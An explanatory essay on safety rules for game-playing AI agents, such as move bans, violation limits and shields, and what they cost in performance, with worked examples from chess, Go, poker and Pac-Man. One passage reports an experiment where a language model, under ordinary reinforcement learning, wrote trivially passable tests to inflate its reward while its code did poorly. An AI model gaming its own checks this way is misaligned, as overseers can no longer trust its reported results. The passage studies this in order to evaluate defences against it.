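# Safety rules for game-playing AI agents and what they cost in performance

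## The question and the terms it needs

A safety rule for a game-playing AI agent is a restriction on its moves, fixed before play begins. Designers impose such rules so that people can predict or prove something about the agent without following every calculation behind its moves. The rules matter most for optimising agents, which are programs that search or learn to find actions with the highest expected value of an objective, such as the result of a chess game. A rule that narrows such an agent's choice may remove the best move. Researchers have measured the resulting loss in performance in Pac-Man, chess, Go, Diplomacy and other games, where results are easy to count and mistakes do no harm outside the game.

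### What Deep Blue's programmers gave up

One reason to expect a loss is an argument about Deep Blue, the IBM chess machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997. Two theorists of AI risk, Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (a book chapter of 2014), reason roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that a machine can do only what its programmers have told it to do, move by move. Deep Blue's programmers would then have had to enter a move for every position that the machine could meet.
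2. Chess has far too many positions for that.
3. Even with unlimited time, the programmers could have entered only what they themselves took to be good moves. The machine would have played no better than they did, and they could not have beaten Kasparov.
4. To build a machine that could beat him, they therefore had to give up predicting its particular moves.
5. They kept a well-founded confidence about where the moves would lead, namely towards positions that the rules of chess count as wins.

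Nobody disputes that the programmers were the weaker players. Hsu, in *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, admits that he knew "close to nothing" about the game when he designed the machine's chip. But a list of moves can be better than its programmers could produce themselves, because it is as strong as the players who supply it. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) name a database of grandmaster games among the reasons for the finished machine's success. No record of past games covers the whole of a new one, however, so once play left the database, Deep Blue had to calculate its moves.

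Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia about AI alignment, reaches the same conclusion with a shorter argument. Anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making those moves, so a weaker player cannot know them. This holds only if the game is too complicated for perfect play, unlike noughts and crosses, and the person works without a machine's help. A reader of the entry objected that somebody could predict every move by carrying out all of Deep Blue's computations on paper, but conceded that this would take too long to be feasible. I think the objection is correct and useful.

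The limit it describes is on what people can foresee without help before the move, so a computer may still be able to check a move that no person could have predicted.

An observer can be confident about who will win a game without being able to predict the moves. In *Belief in Intelligence*, on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". An amateur would guess the same next move for either player but still expect Kasparov to win. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* takes this further by inventing a player called RandomBlue. An observer assigns a probability to each of Deep Blue's legal moves, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. The observer then has the same forecast of the next move for both players, but very different forecasts of the result. If Deep Blue makes a move the observer thought unlikely, it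 has probably found something better than the observer saw, whereas an unlikely move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

This is a problem for safety rules. A ban on every move that surprises the overseer would prevent many of RandomBlue's blunders, but also many of the moves in which Deep Blue surpasses the overseer. The best-known surprise of this kind is Move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo. *Google's Go victory shows AI thinking can be unpredictable* (Tapson, 2016) quotes a commentator who called it "not a human move".

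People saw the problem long before Deep Blue. Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950) acknowledged that a chess machine might defeat the designer of its program. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener reported that existing checkers programs that learned from their games could beat their programmers, and so escaped the programmers' "completely effective control".

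### How far the argument reaches

Do designers give up what they built an agent for if they insist on moves they can approve in advance? According to the Deep Blue argument, they do in the extreme case where approval means choosing every move. A safety rule is usually much less restrictive, forbidding some moves and letting the agent choose among the rest.

A person can also be sure of something about all of an agent's moves without predicting any of them. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of a novice who cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but who knows that the program will not reach out and upset the board. So the answer depends on whether the designer can state what matters as a limit on moves, and whether that limit still allows a best line of play.

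Bostrom and Yudkowsky doubt that designers can state such a limit for a general AI that acts in thousands of unforeseen contexts. They argue that there may be no simple description of good behaviour in those contexts, and that designers would have to specify acceptable consequences and verify what the system is trying to do. A limit is easier to state for a board game, because its designer can at least list the pieces, the squares and the legal moves.

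In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) describe a method that trains an agent only towards plans that an overseer judges to be good. They acknowledge that such an agent will not learn strategies that people cannot understand, whether harmful or excellent. Whether the safety gain outweighs the lost performance depends, in their view, on how much harm or benefit novel strategies can bring and how likely the agent is to learn each kind. They did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, whose capacity for harm they considered limited.

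### Policy, value, search and learning

In chess, a *state* is the position on the board plus any other information the rules depend on, such as whether each side still has the right to castle. An *action* is a legal move. A *policy* is a complete plan of play that specifies the move, or the probability of each move, for every state. For example, "capture if you can, otherwise move at random" is a policy.

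The *value* of a position is the average result the agent can expect from it under a given policy. If a win counts as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, a position from which the agent would win 50% of games, draw 30% and lose 20% has a value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.3. Against the same opponent, a position can have a high value under a grandmaster's policy and a negative one under a beginner's.

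*Search* means looking ahead from the current position through possible moves and replies. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced DeepMind's program AlphaZero, which combines search with a neural network. The network takes in a position and outputs a probability p for each move and an estimate v of the game's result. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) calls the probabilities a "first glance" at the board, and they decide which moves the search tries first. The search then simulates many continuations, and at each position it favours moves that have a high probability, have led to high values so far, and have had few visits. When the simulations end, AlphaZero chooses its move according to how often the search visited each candidate. Because the network guides it, the search is very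 selective. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish, the strong conventional program that it played.

*Reinforcement learning* is learning by trial from a numerical reward. Its aim, in the notation of *Diversifying AI* (2023), a paper on varied styles of play in AlphaZero, is the policy

π = argmax E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ₊₁) ]

where r is the reward on reaching the next state, E is the expected value, and γ is a discount factor that can make later rewards count for less. In chess the only reward is the result at the end. Without discounting, the formula therefore reduces to the expected result of the game.

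AlphaZero starts with random network settings and plays against itself. After each game, training adjusts the network to reduce the quantity

(z − v)² − Σ q(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game and q(a) is the probability that the search gave to move a. The first term pulls the network's estimate towards z, and the second pulls its initial move probabilities towards q. The third keeps the network's parameters θ small, and c sets how strongly. The loop improves play because, as *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) explains, games played with search are slightly better than the games on which the network last trained. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training. Its designers gave it no knowledge of chess beyond the rules, so the gap between what they could specify and what the program could play was wider than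 with Deep Blue.

### Rules of the game and safety rules

A safety rule binds only the designer's own agent, whereas the rules of chess bind both players. If the designer forbids the agent to castle, the opponent may still do so, and may also plan an attack on a king that has fewer ways to reach safety. If tournament organisers abolish castling for both players, the result is a different game, which AlphaZero can learn from scratch. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* explores alternative rule sets of this general kind.

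More exactly, a safety rule picks out, for every state, which of the legal actions the agent may take. The cost of the rule is the best value achievable without it minus the best value achievable under it. Designers have several ways to impose one:

- They can block the forbidden move before it reaches the board, with a filter known as a shield.
- They can take points off in training whenever the agent breaks the rule, which discourages the move without making it impossible.
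- They can hold the agent's choices close to an anchor policy, a model of how people play.
- They can require an overseer's approval of the plan, as Farquhar and colleagues do when they reward each step for its apparent usefulness later and ignore how the later steps turn out.

### Three measures of loss

A rule can reduce an agent's performance on one measure but not on another. The *score* is the number that the agent maximises. The *win rate* is the share of games that it wins against a stated opponent, with a draw counted as half a win. In chess, each can be calculated from the other. If a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, an average score of m gives a win rate of (1 + m)/2. In Pac-Man, however, the player collects points for eating ghosts, so a rule against eating them may lower the score of an agent that still clears every level.

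The *true objective* is what the designer wants from the agent, and the score may measure it well or badly. Farquhar and colleagues observe that winning at chess is clearly defined, but that in the video game StarCraft people may assume unstated limits, such as a cap on actions per minute. Wiener warned in 1960 that a machine that learns war from a badly specified war game may win "on points" while sacrificing national survival.

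A restriction can even move the score and the true objective in opposite directions. In one experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model earned high measured reward by learning to write tests that were trivial to pass, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The model trained under the approval requirement earned less measured reward but wrote better code, so the restriction would have looked harmful to anyone who checked only the score.

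For playing strength, researchers often convert the win rate w into an Elo difference:

difference = 400 · log₁₀(w / (1 − w))

Equal players have w = 0.5 and an Elo difference of zero. In the match that Silver and colleagues report, AlphaZero won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none. Its win rate was (28 + 36)/100 = 0.64, and 400 · log₁₀(0.64/0.36) is almost exactly 100 Elo points. If the games count as independent samples, the 95% margin on the win rate is about ±4.5 percentage points, so the Elo difference could be between roughly 67 and 135 points. Frequent draws between strong chess programs also compress the scale, so equal Elo losses in chess and in Go may not mean equal losses of skill.

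The formula also converts a rating difference into an expected score. If a safety rule lowers an agent's rating by 50 Elo points, the restricted agent should score about 43% against an unrestricted copy of itself. With a 200-point drop, it should score about 24%.

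## How much a forbidden move can cost

A safety rule takes policies away from an agent and gives it no new ones, so it cannot raise the best value that the agent could achieve. To prove this, suppose that the game has finitely many positions and moves and always ends, which ensures that a best policy exists, and that the opponents' way of playing does not change. Let Π be the set of all the agent's policies, Π_R the set of policies that obey a rule R, and V(π) the value of policy π from the start of the game. Then

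max V(π) over Π_R ≤ max V(π) over Π

The inequality holds because the best policy that obeys the rule, π_R, is also in Π, so the best policy in Π must be worth at least as much as π_R.

The cost of the rule is the right-hand side minus the left. It is zero exactly when some best policy obeys the rule. If one does, it belongs to both sets, so the two maxima are equal. Conversely, if the maxima are equal, no policy has a higher value than π_R, so π_R is a best policy that obeys the rule.

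A game can have many best policies, and a rule doesn't lower the agent's performance as long as it allows at least one of them. In chess, for example, an agent can still win when a winning move is forbidden if another move also wins. A rule also causes no performance loss if it applies only in positions that the agent can avoid without doing worse. But two rules that are harmless separately can lower performance together. If exactly two moves win and each rule forbids one of them, the agent has no winning move left.

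*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) studies a Pac-Man rule against eating ghosts. This is a *binding rule*, meaning that every highest-scoring policy breaks it. Obeying the rule therefore lowers the best achievable score, but it may still serve the designer's aim, since the score may not measure everything the designer wants.

### Adding up the losses move by move

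The inequality gives the sign of the cost but not its size. To find the size, researchers use the *performance difference lemma*, which splits the performance gap between two policies into contributions from single moves. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* credits the lemma to Kakade and Langford's *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002), and *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help* (2026) traces it to work by Howard in 1960.

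Let V\*(s) be the value of position s if the agent plays the best unrestricted policy from there on. Let Q\*(s, a) be the value of making move a in position s and playing the best unrestricted policy afterwards. The best move has Q\*(s, a) = V\*(s), and any other move loses the difference. For a policy π in a game where the agent makes T moves, the lemma is

V\*(s₁) − V^π(s₁) = E[ Σ ( V\*(sₜ) − Q\*(sₜ, aₜ) ) ]

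where the sum runs from t = 1 to T and E averages over the games that π actually plays. The derivation is short when the only reward is the result at the end:

1. After move aₜ and the opponent's reply, the agent is in position sₜ₊₁. So Q\*(sₜ, aₜ) is the average of V\*(sₜ₊₁).
2. On average, each term in the sum therefore equals V\*(sₜ) − V\*(sₜ₊₁).
3. When the terms are added, every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. Only V\*(s₁) and the average of V\*(sₜ) after the last move remain.
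4. After the last move, V\* is simply the result of the game, and its average under π is V^π(s₁).

Each term assumes perfect, unrestricted play after the move in question, even though the agent must go on obeying the rule. The sum still counts every loss once, because any later loss appears in a later term. The lemma holds only if the opponents' policies stay fixed. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) states a version for one player among several, with extra terms for risk, and it also holds the other players' policies constant.

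The lemma applies to any policy, but the performance lost to the rule is the loss under the best policy that obeys it. Suppose move A loses nothing by itself but half the time leads to a position where the rule forbids the only good move, and the substitute lowers the chance of winning by 10 percentage points. Move B lowers it by 1 point and avoids the problem. An agent that accounts for the rule when planning plays B and loses 1 point. An agent that ignores the rule until it blocks a move plays A and loses 5 points on average, so a designer who measured this agent would overestimate the loss due to the rule by a factor of five.

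### Small losses and decisive ones

Suppose an agent makes 40 moves per game and has a 50% win rate. A safety rule forbids its best move in 5% of positions, and playing the best permitted move instead lowers its chance of winning by 2 percentage points each time. The rule affects two moves per game on average, so the win rate falls by 2 × 2 = 4 percentage points, from 50% to 46%. This is a loss of about 28 Elo points.

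Other combinations of frequency and size give quite different results:

| When the rule forbids the best move | Loss each time | Expected loss per game | Win rate | Elo difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 positions per game | 2 points | 4 points | 46% | −28 |
| 20 positions per game | 0.1 points | 2 points | 48% | −14 |
| 20 positions per game | none, an equal move is available | 0 | 50% | 0 |
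| 1 position in every 10 games | 60 points | 6 points | 44% | −42 |

The rule in the last row interferes only once in 400 moves but lowers performance the most, three times as much as the rule in the second row, which interferes in half of all positions. In chess, for example, a pawn that reaches the far side of the board may become a queen, rook, bishop or knight, and players nearly always choose the queen. A rule that required a queen would make no difference in most games, but in a few positions a knight gives checkmate at once and a queen does not.

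The number of times a rule overrides an agent is a poor measure of how much the rule hurts performance. The win rate is a better measure, but it takes many games to estimate. In a match without draws between nearly equal players, the 95% margin of error shrinks to 4 percentage points only after about 600 games. A designer who plays 100 games and finds no significant drop in performance has not ruled out any of the losses in the table.

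### Paying for each violation

The rules so far forbid a move absolutely. A designer may instead tolerate a limited number of violations. The standard model for this is the *constrained Markov decision process*. A Markov decision process is a decision problem in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds a limit on a second quantity. If C(π) is the expected number of violations per game under policy π, the problem is to

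maximise V(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

The agent may never break the rule when d = 0, but may break it once every two games on average when d = 0.5.

To solve such a problem, one can put a price λ ≥ 0, called a *Lagrange multiplier*, on violations and maximise

L(π, λ) = V(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

For a policy within the limit, C(π) − d is zero or negative, so the second term never lowers its value. The maximum of L over all policies is therefore at least as high as the best value within the limit, for any non-negative Lagrange multiplier. The next step is to find the multiplier that makes this upper bound as low as possible. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the lowest bound equals the best value within the limit, assuming bounded rewards and at least one policy that stays strictly below the limit. Altman, in *Constrained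 Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, had earlier reached the same kind of result by writing the problem as a pair of linear programmes.

An absolute ban can't meet the condition about room to spare, because no policy can break a rule fewer than zero times. But with finitely many positions and moves, the problem is an ordinary linear programme, and the two values agree even without room to spare.

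Economists call the multiplier at the solution a *shadow price*. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) defines it as the rate at which the best value would improve if the limit were looser. For a safety rule, it is also roughly the rate at which the best value would worsen if the limit were slightly tighter. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) adds that the shadow price is zero when the limit does not affect the solution, and that the estimate holds only for small changes.

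The figures in the table show how far wrong a large extrapolation can go. Imagine a single rule that costs the agent 2 points in two positions of every game and 60 points in one position in every ten games. Assume that these positions turn up whether or not the agent has broken the rule before. An unrestricted agent breaks the rule 2.1 times per game. Under a limit, the best policy saves its violations for the moves that are worth most:

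| Allowed violations per game (d) | Loss compared with no rule | Price of a slightly tighter limit, per violation |
|---|---|---|
| more than 2.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 2 points | 2 points |
| 0.1 | 4 points | 60 points |
| 0 | 10 points | no tighter limit exists |

Extrapolating the performance loss at d = 1.1 to a complete ban would predict a total loss of 4.2 points. The true loss is 10 points, which lowers the win rate in an even match from 50% to 40%. Most of that loss comes from removing the last tenth of a violation.

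In general, each further cut in the limit on violations lowers the best achievable value by at least as much as the previous cut of the same size. Suppose that one policy never breaks the rule and another breaks it twice per game. Tossing a coin before each game to choose between them gives the average of their values and one violation per game on average. Paternain and colleagues show that a single policy, choosing only by the current state, can reproduce any such mixture, so the best policy for a limit of one violation must do at least as well.

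An average limit has some awkward properties as a safety rule. An agent that breaks a rule ten times in one game and never in the next nine meets a limit of one violation per game. The best policy may also have to act at random. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post on the theory, shows this with two states and a single step that counts. On the left, the agent may stay and get nothing, or move right for a reward of 1 and a safety score of −1. If it starts on the right, it gets 1 on both counts. The average safety score must not be negative. Suppose that three starts in four are on the left:

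- Always moving gives an average reward of 1 and a safety score of −0.5, which breaks the limit.
- Always staying gives 0.25 on both counts.
- Moving with probability 1/3 gives a reward of 0.5 and a safety score of exactly 0.

The random policy earns twice as much as the best predictable policy within the limit. But according to the post, randomness is hard to defend where people want accountability and explanations. It also defeats much of the purpose of a rule that was adopted so that people would know what the agent will do in a given position.

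The designer also can't solve the problem by computing the right penalty and fixing it in advance. In the example with the limit of 1.1, the right penalty is 2 points per violation. An agent that loses 2 points for a violation that gains it 2 points is indifferent, so it may break the rule 0.1 times per game or 2.1 times for the same net value. With any higher penalty it skips all the small violations, and with any lower one it commits them all. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes the general point that the best multiplier may give no information about the best policy.

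### Agents that misjudge their moves

The inequality compares the best policy under the rule with the best policy without it. Real programs seldom play either policy because they act on estimates, and their errors can reduce performance more than the rule does.

*Reinforcement Learning* gives a bound on the loss caused by errors in an agent's estimates of Q\*. If no estimate is wrong by more than ε, and the agent always picks the move with the highest estimate, it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. The bound includes a factor of 2 because the agent may underrate the best move by ε and overrate its chosen move by ε. In a 40-move game without discounting, the same reasoning gives a loss of at most 2ε per move, or 80ε in total, so errors of half a percentage point could add up to a loss of 40 points. This is a worst case, but it is so far above 4 points that a rule that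 lowers performance by 4 points in theory could still improve it in practice.

Suppose that a position has one good move, worth 50%, and nine weak moves, each worth 40%. The program rates the good move correctly but has an independent 5% chance of rating each weak move above 50%, and it chooses the move it rates highest. The chance that it overrates at least one weak move is 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37%, so the expected loss is 3.7 points. A rule that forbids eight of the weak moves cuts the expected loss to 0.5 points. In theory the rule makes no difference, because the best achievable value is 50% with or without it, but it improves this program's expected result by 3.2 points.

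The gain depends on the rule's author knowing something that the program does not. If the rule forbade the good move instead, the program would lose 6.3 points in that position, because it would get 40% every time. The gain shrinks as the program's estimates improve, and a rule cannot help an agent that never overrates a bad move, though it can still hurt it. When a learning agent improves under a rule, in Pac-Man for instance, the improvement may therefore disappear with longer training or deeper search.

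### Commitments that other players can see

The proof also assumed that the opponents' policies were fixed. If opponents can see the rule and respond to it, the agent may gain from having fewer options, even if it plays perfectly.

The usual illustration is the game of Chicken. Two drivers head towards each other, and each chooses to swerve or go straight. If both swerve, each gets 3. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. If neither swerves, both get 0. If the opponent swerves with probability q, swerving earns 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q on average, and going straight earns 5q. The two are equal at q = 1/3. So in the game's *mixed equilibrium*, each driver swerves one time in three and earns 5/3 on average, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone.

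Now suppose that the first driver cannot swerve, and the second knows it. The second driver gets 1 for swerving and 0 for crashing, and so swerves, which gives the first driver 5.

All of the gain comes from the change in the opponent's behaviour. If the opponent keeps swerving one time in three, the driver who can only go straight still gets 5 × 1/3 = 5/3 on average. The gain also depends on the starting equilibrium. Chicken has two other equilibria, in which one driver always goes straight and the other always swerves. A driver who already gets 5 gains nothing by losing the ability to swerve.

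The rule that helps here forbids swerving, the cautious option. A safety rule would more naturally forbid going straight. An opponent who knows that the driver must swerve does best by going straight, which earns 5 rather than 3. The restricted driver then gets 1, which is less than the 5/3 of the mixed equilibrium. When the opponent knows about a rule, it can help the restricted player or hurt them more than a hidden rule would, depending on which move it forbids.

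The economist Thomas Schelling worked out when such commitments succeed. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), he claims that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In one of his examples, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to him, so he would refuse it. A seller who knows this must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

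Schelling sets out several conditions and risks:

- The other side has to see and understand the commitment. Otherwise it is "a needless surrender of flexibility".
- It has to be hard to undo. The seller might offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet, and the bargaining would start again. By the same logic, a safety rule that the designer can suspend during a negotiation is a weak commitment.
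- Both sides may commit themselves before either has heard from the other. If each has posted a binding letter with an incompatible price, there is no sale. In Chicken, the equivalent is a crash.

These arguments are based on examples. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled continually seeing his ideas confirmed while he worked on foreign-aid and military negotiations, but he acknowledged in the 1956 essay itself that an observer can seldom tell a deliberate commitment from an accidental one.

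### Why commitment does not help in chess or two-player poker

In a two-player *zero-sum* game, one player's gain is always the other's loss. Chess, Go and two-player poker are of this kind. Here a player can ask what average result is safe whatever the opponent does. Let Σ₁ be the set of the player's strategies, Σ_R the set of those that obey the rule, Σ₂ the set of the opponent's strategies, and u the player's average result. The guaranteed value is the best worst case:

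max over Σ₁ of ( min over Σ₂ of u )

Replacing Σ₁ with the smaller set Σ_R cannot raise this number, for the same reason as before. This now holds without assuming a fixed opponent, because the minimum already accounts for the most damaging reply to each strategy, including the reply of an opponent who knows the rule and has prepared for it. In Chicken, the opponent gave way because that was better than crashing. In a zero-sum game, the opponent loses exactly what the committed player gains from a concession, so an opponent with a better reply has no reason to concede.

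Rock-paper-scissors shows how much a player can lose when the opponent knows which move is forbidden. A player who chooses each option a third of the time averages zero against any opponent. If a rule forbids scissors, the best remaining strategy is to play rock a third of the time and paper two-thirds. An opponent who knows the rule can then play either scissors or paper and win an average of a third of the stake per round. The same rule makes no difference against an opponent who chooses uniformly at random. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* points out that every strategy averages zero against such an opponent, but only the uniform strategy cannot be exploited. A test against a fixed opponent can therefore show no loss from a rule that would make the player lose steadily to a well-prepared one.

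Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009) found in *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* that a poker program should not always have as many bets as possible. Full poker was too large to solve, so programmers solved a simplified version, with fewer bet sizes or with similar hands treated as identical, and used the solution in the real game. The researchers tested this method on Leduc Hold'em, a poker game with a six-card deck that is small enough for exact calculation. They measured *exploitability*, which is how much a perfect opponent wins beyond what the game itself is worth, in thousandths of a small bet per hand. Each player started with 12 chips and could always bet them all ("all-in"), and most of the simplified games added bets in proportion to the pot.

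| Bets open to the program | Bets open to the opponent in the simplified game | Exploitability in the full game |
|---|---|---|
| all-in | all-in | 238.0 |
| pot, all-in | all-in | 246.2 |
| pot, all-in | pot, all-in | 373.3 |
| half pot, pot, double pot, all-in | the same four | 94.0 |
| all-in | every bet in the full game | 5.7 |
| pot, all-in | every bet in the full game | 2.8 |
| half pot, pot, double pot, all-in | every bet in the full game | 0.4 |

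Giving the program a second bet size made it slightly easier to exploit, and giving the same bet to both sides made it much easier. Because the game is small, these figures have no sampling error. The last three rows are consistent with the theorem, since giving the program more bets made it less exploitable whenever the simplified game included all of the opponent's options.

The harm therefore came from the incomplete model of the opponent. Waugh and colleagues explain it with a game in which the player chooses between A and B and the opponent has four replies. A earns between 0 and 8 depending on the reply, while B always earns at least 5. Suppose the simplified game contains only the reply against which A earns 8 and B earns 5. A program that may play only B still earns at least 5 in the full game. A program that may play either move chooses A to exploit a weakness that exists only in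 its model, and a real opponent can hold it to 0.

A ban on A would protect this program, much as a ban on overrated moves protects a chess program with poor estimates. Such a ban is harder to choose in real poker, where nobody can calculate the exploitability of each version. Among the Leduc programs that faced a simplified opponent, the one with four bet sizes was the least exploitable, so the results do not favour small sets of bets in general. Waugh and colleagues acknowledge that, roughly speaking, the program that had solved the largest simplified game won the annual computer poker competition each year.

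## Filters that block forbidden moves during play

A shield is a filter that blocks moves that would break a safety rule, such as "never touch a ghost" in Pac-Man. Whether a move is safe depends on the position, and a fatal move can come well before Pac-Man meets the ghost, such as when he turns into a dead end. The shield uses a model of the game to work out automatically which moves to block in each position. It needs to see only the position and the available moves, so the agent can be a neural network whose workings nobody understands.

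### Building a shield

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, worked out the construction on which later shields build. One of their examples is a hot-water tank, which is not a game but makes the arithmetic easy. The tank holds up to 100 litres. While the inflow valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in every second, and 0 to 1 litres flow out at all times. A learning agent operates the valve and tries to save energy. It must never let the tank overflow or run dry, and after each switch it must leave the valve alone for at least three seconds to limit wear. The construction has five steps:

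1. Write the rule in *temporal logic*, which is ordinary logic with added symbols for time. G means "at every step from now on" and X means "at the next step". The limits on the water become G(level > 0) and G(level < 100). The limit on closing the valve becomes G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)). In words, if the valve is open now and closed a second later, it stays closed for two more seconds. A matching formula covers opening. The rule has to be of the kind "something bad never happens", so that any violation shows up after a finite number of steps.
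2. Build a simplified model of the environment. It needs only what the rule depends on, here the water level and the recent valve settings. It lists what could happen after each action and leaves out the heater's energy use, which the agent has to learn.
3. Combine the rule and the model into a game between the agent and the environment. In each round the environment chooses a water level that the model allows, and the agent then chooses a valve setting. The agent loses if the rule is ever broken. For the tank, this game has 602 states.
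4. Find the *winning region*, the set of states from which the agent can keep the rule for ever, whatever the environment does. Begin with all the states in which the rule is still intact. Remove each state where the environment has some choice that leaves the agent with no action leading to a remaining state. Repeat until there is nothing left to remove.
5. In every state of the winning region, block the actions that could lead out of it.

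The finished shield forbids the agent to open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. This limit comes from the look-ahead rather than from the rule itself. Once opened, the valve would have to stay open for three seconds, during which 6 litres could flow in and none flow out. When the tank is nearly empty, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, since up to 3 litres could drain away before the agent may open it again.

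Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield keeps the agent within the rule both during and after training, as long as the environment behaves as the model allows. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, meaning it blocks an action only if taking it could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the model. This limits which actions the shield can block, but not how much blocking them can lower the agent's score.

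### Offering safe moves or correcting unsafe ones

Designers can place the filter before or after the agent's decision. A *preemptive* shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, so the agent is effectively playing a different game in which the unsafe actions do not exist. Alshiekh and colleagues show that a learning method that converges in ordinary games also converges in this one, as long as the agent can see the state of the shield. *ProSh* (2025) includes an optimality theorem for shielded agents in games without chance.

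A *post-posed* shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces any unsafe choice, so it can protect a fully trained agent that has no information about the shield. But such an agent does not plan around the rule, so it may lose more performance than the rule itself requires.

If the agent is still learning, the designer must also decide what it should learn from a blocked choice. The designer can penalize the blocked action or credit it with the reward that the substitute earned, but with the second option the agent may keep proposing unsafe actions forever. The agent can also rank several actions, and the shield then carries out the highest-ranked safe one.

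These details can affect performance even when the rule stays the same. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' tests, a robot had to visit two regions of a 15 × 9 grid without hitting the walls or another moving robot. Only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty for blocked ones found the best route. Shielded agents that proposed one action at a time or received penalties settled on a worse route. The rule allowed the best route, so the loss came from how these agents learned.

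### When every move carries some risk

If ghosts move partly at random, Pac-Man may have no move that is certain to be safe, and a strict shield would block everything. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore compare the risks of the available moves. Let risk(a) be the probability that the agent breaks the rule within a set number of steps if it takes action a now and the safest actions afterwards. The shield allows a if

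δ · risk(a) ≤ lowest risk of any available action

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 1, only the safest actions remain. With δ = 0, the shield blocks nothing. In between, an action may be at most 1/δ times as risky as the safest one, so δ = 0.5 allows twice the lowest risk.

Suppose Pac-Man stands at a crossing with four exits. The value of each exit is the average final score, after deducting points lost to ghosts, if Pac-Man takes that exit and then plays as well as possible.

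| Exit | Risk | Value | Highest δ that allows it | Loss if this is the best exit left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 40% | 100 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Right | 10% | 90 | 0.2 | 10 |
| Left | 4% | 70 | 0.5 | 30 |
| Up | 2% | 40 | 1 | 60 |

The loss is zero for δ up to 0.05, 10 points above 0.05, 30 points above 0.2, and 60 points above 0.5. Small changes in δ usually make no difference, but raising it from 0.5 to 0.51 increases the loss by 30 points.

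A designer could instead allow an action if its chance of staying safe is at least δ times that of the safest action. This rule and the comparison of risks agree at δ = 0 and δ = 1 but can differ greatly in between. At the crossing, the chances of staying safe are 98%, 96%, 90% and 60%. With δ = 0.9, comparing these chances blocks only the exit down, and the agent loses 10 points. Comparing risks leaves only the exit up, and the agent loses 60.

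If some action is perfectly safe, the lowest risk is zero, so the formula that Jansen and colleagues use blocks every action with any risk at all, even one in a million, whenever δ is above zero. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) describes a shield that avoids this by setting an absolute limit λ on the risk. If no action meets the limit, the shield allows only the safest one. At the crossing, λ = 0.05 would allow the exits left and up.

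None of these thresholds limits the risk over a whole game. The calculation assumes that the agent plays safely after the current move, but the shield lets it take another risk on the next one. If a move has a 1% chance of disaster and λ is 0.01, the shield allows it every time. An agent that takes 50 such moves has about a 40% chance of disaster (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices may break the rule with high probability. They considered a stricter shield that limits the risk however badly the agent plays later, but it could leave the agent with no allowed moves.

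### Scores with and without a shield

Alshiekh and colleagues found that shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones in all four of their test settings, and learned faster in most:

- In the grid worlds, only unshielded agents ever received negative rewards. On a 9 × 9 grid with bombs, an unshielded agent that received large penalties for unsafe actions never reached the top score, which the shielded agent did.
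- In a driving simulation, the unshielded car was still crashing when training ended. The shielded car never crashed, and it learned faster.
- In the water tank, shielded and unshielded agents both found an optimal policy, but the shielded ones needed much less time.
- In the Atari game Seaquest, the agent commands a submarine that rescues divers. The shield made it surface before its oxygen ran out, and stopped it from surfacing without divers while it had oxygen to spare. The score was about the same with and without the shield.

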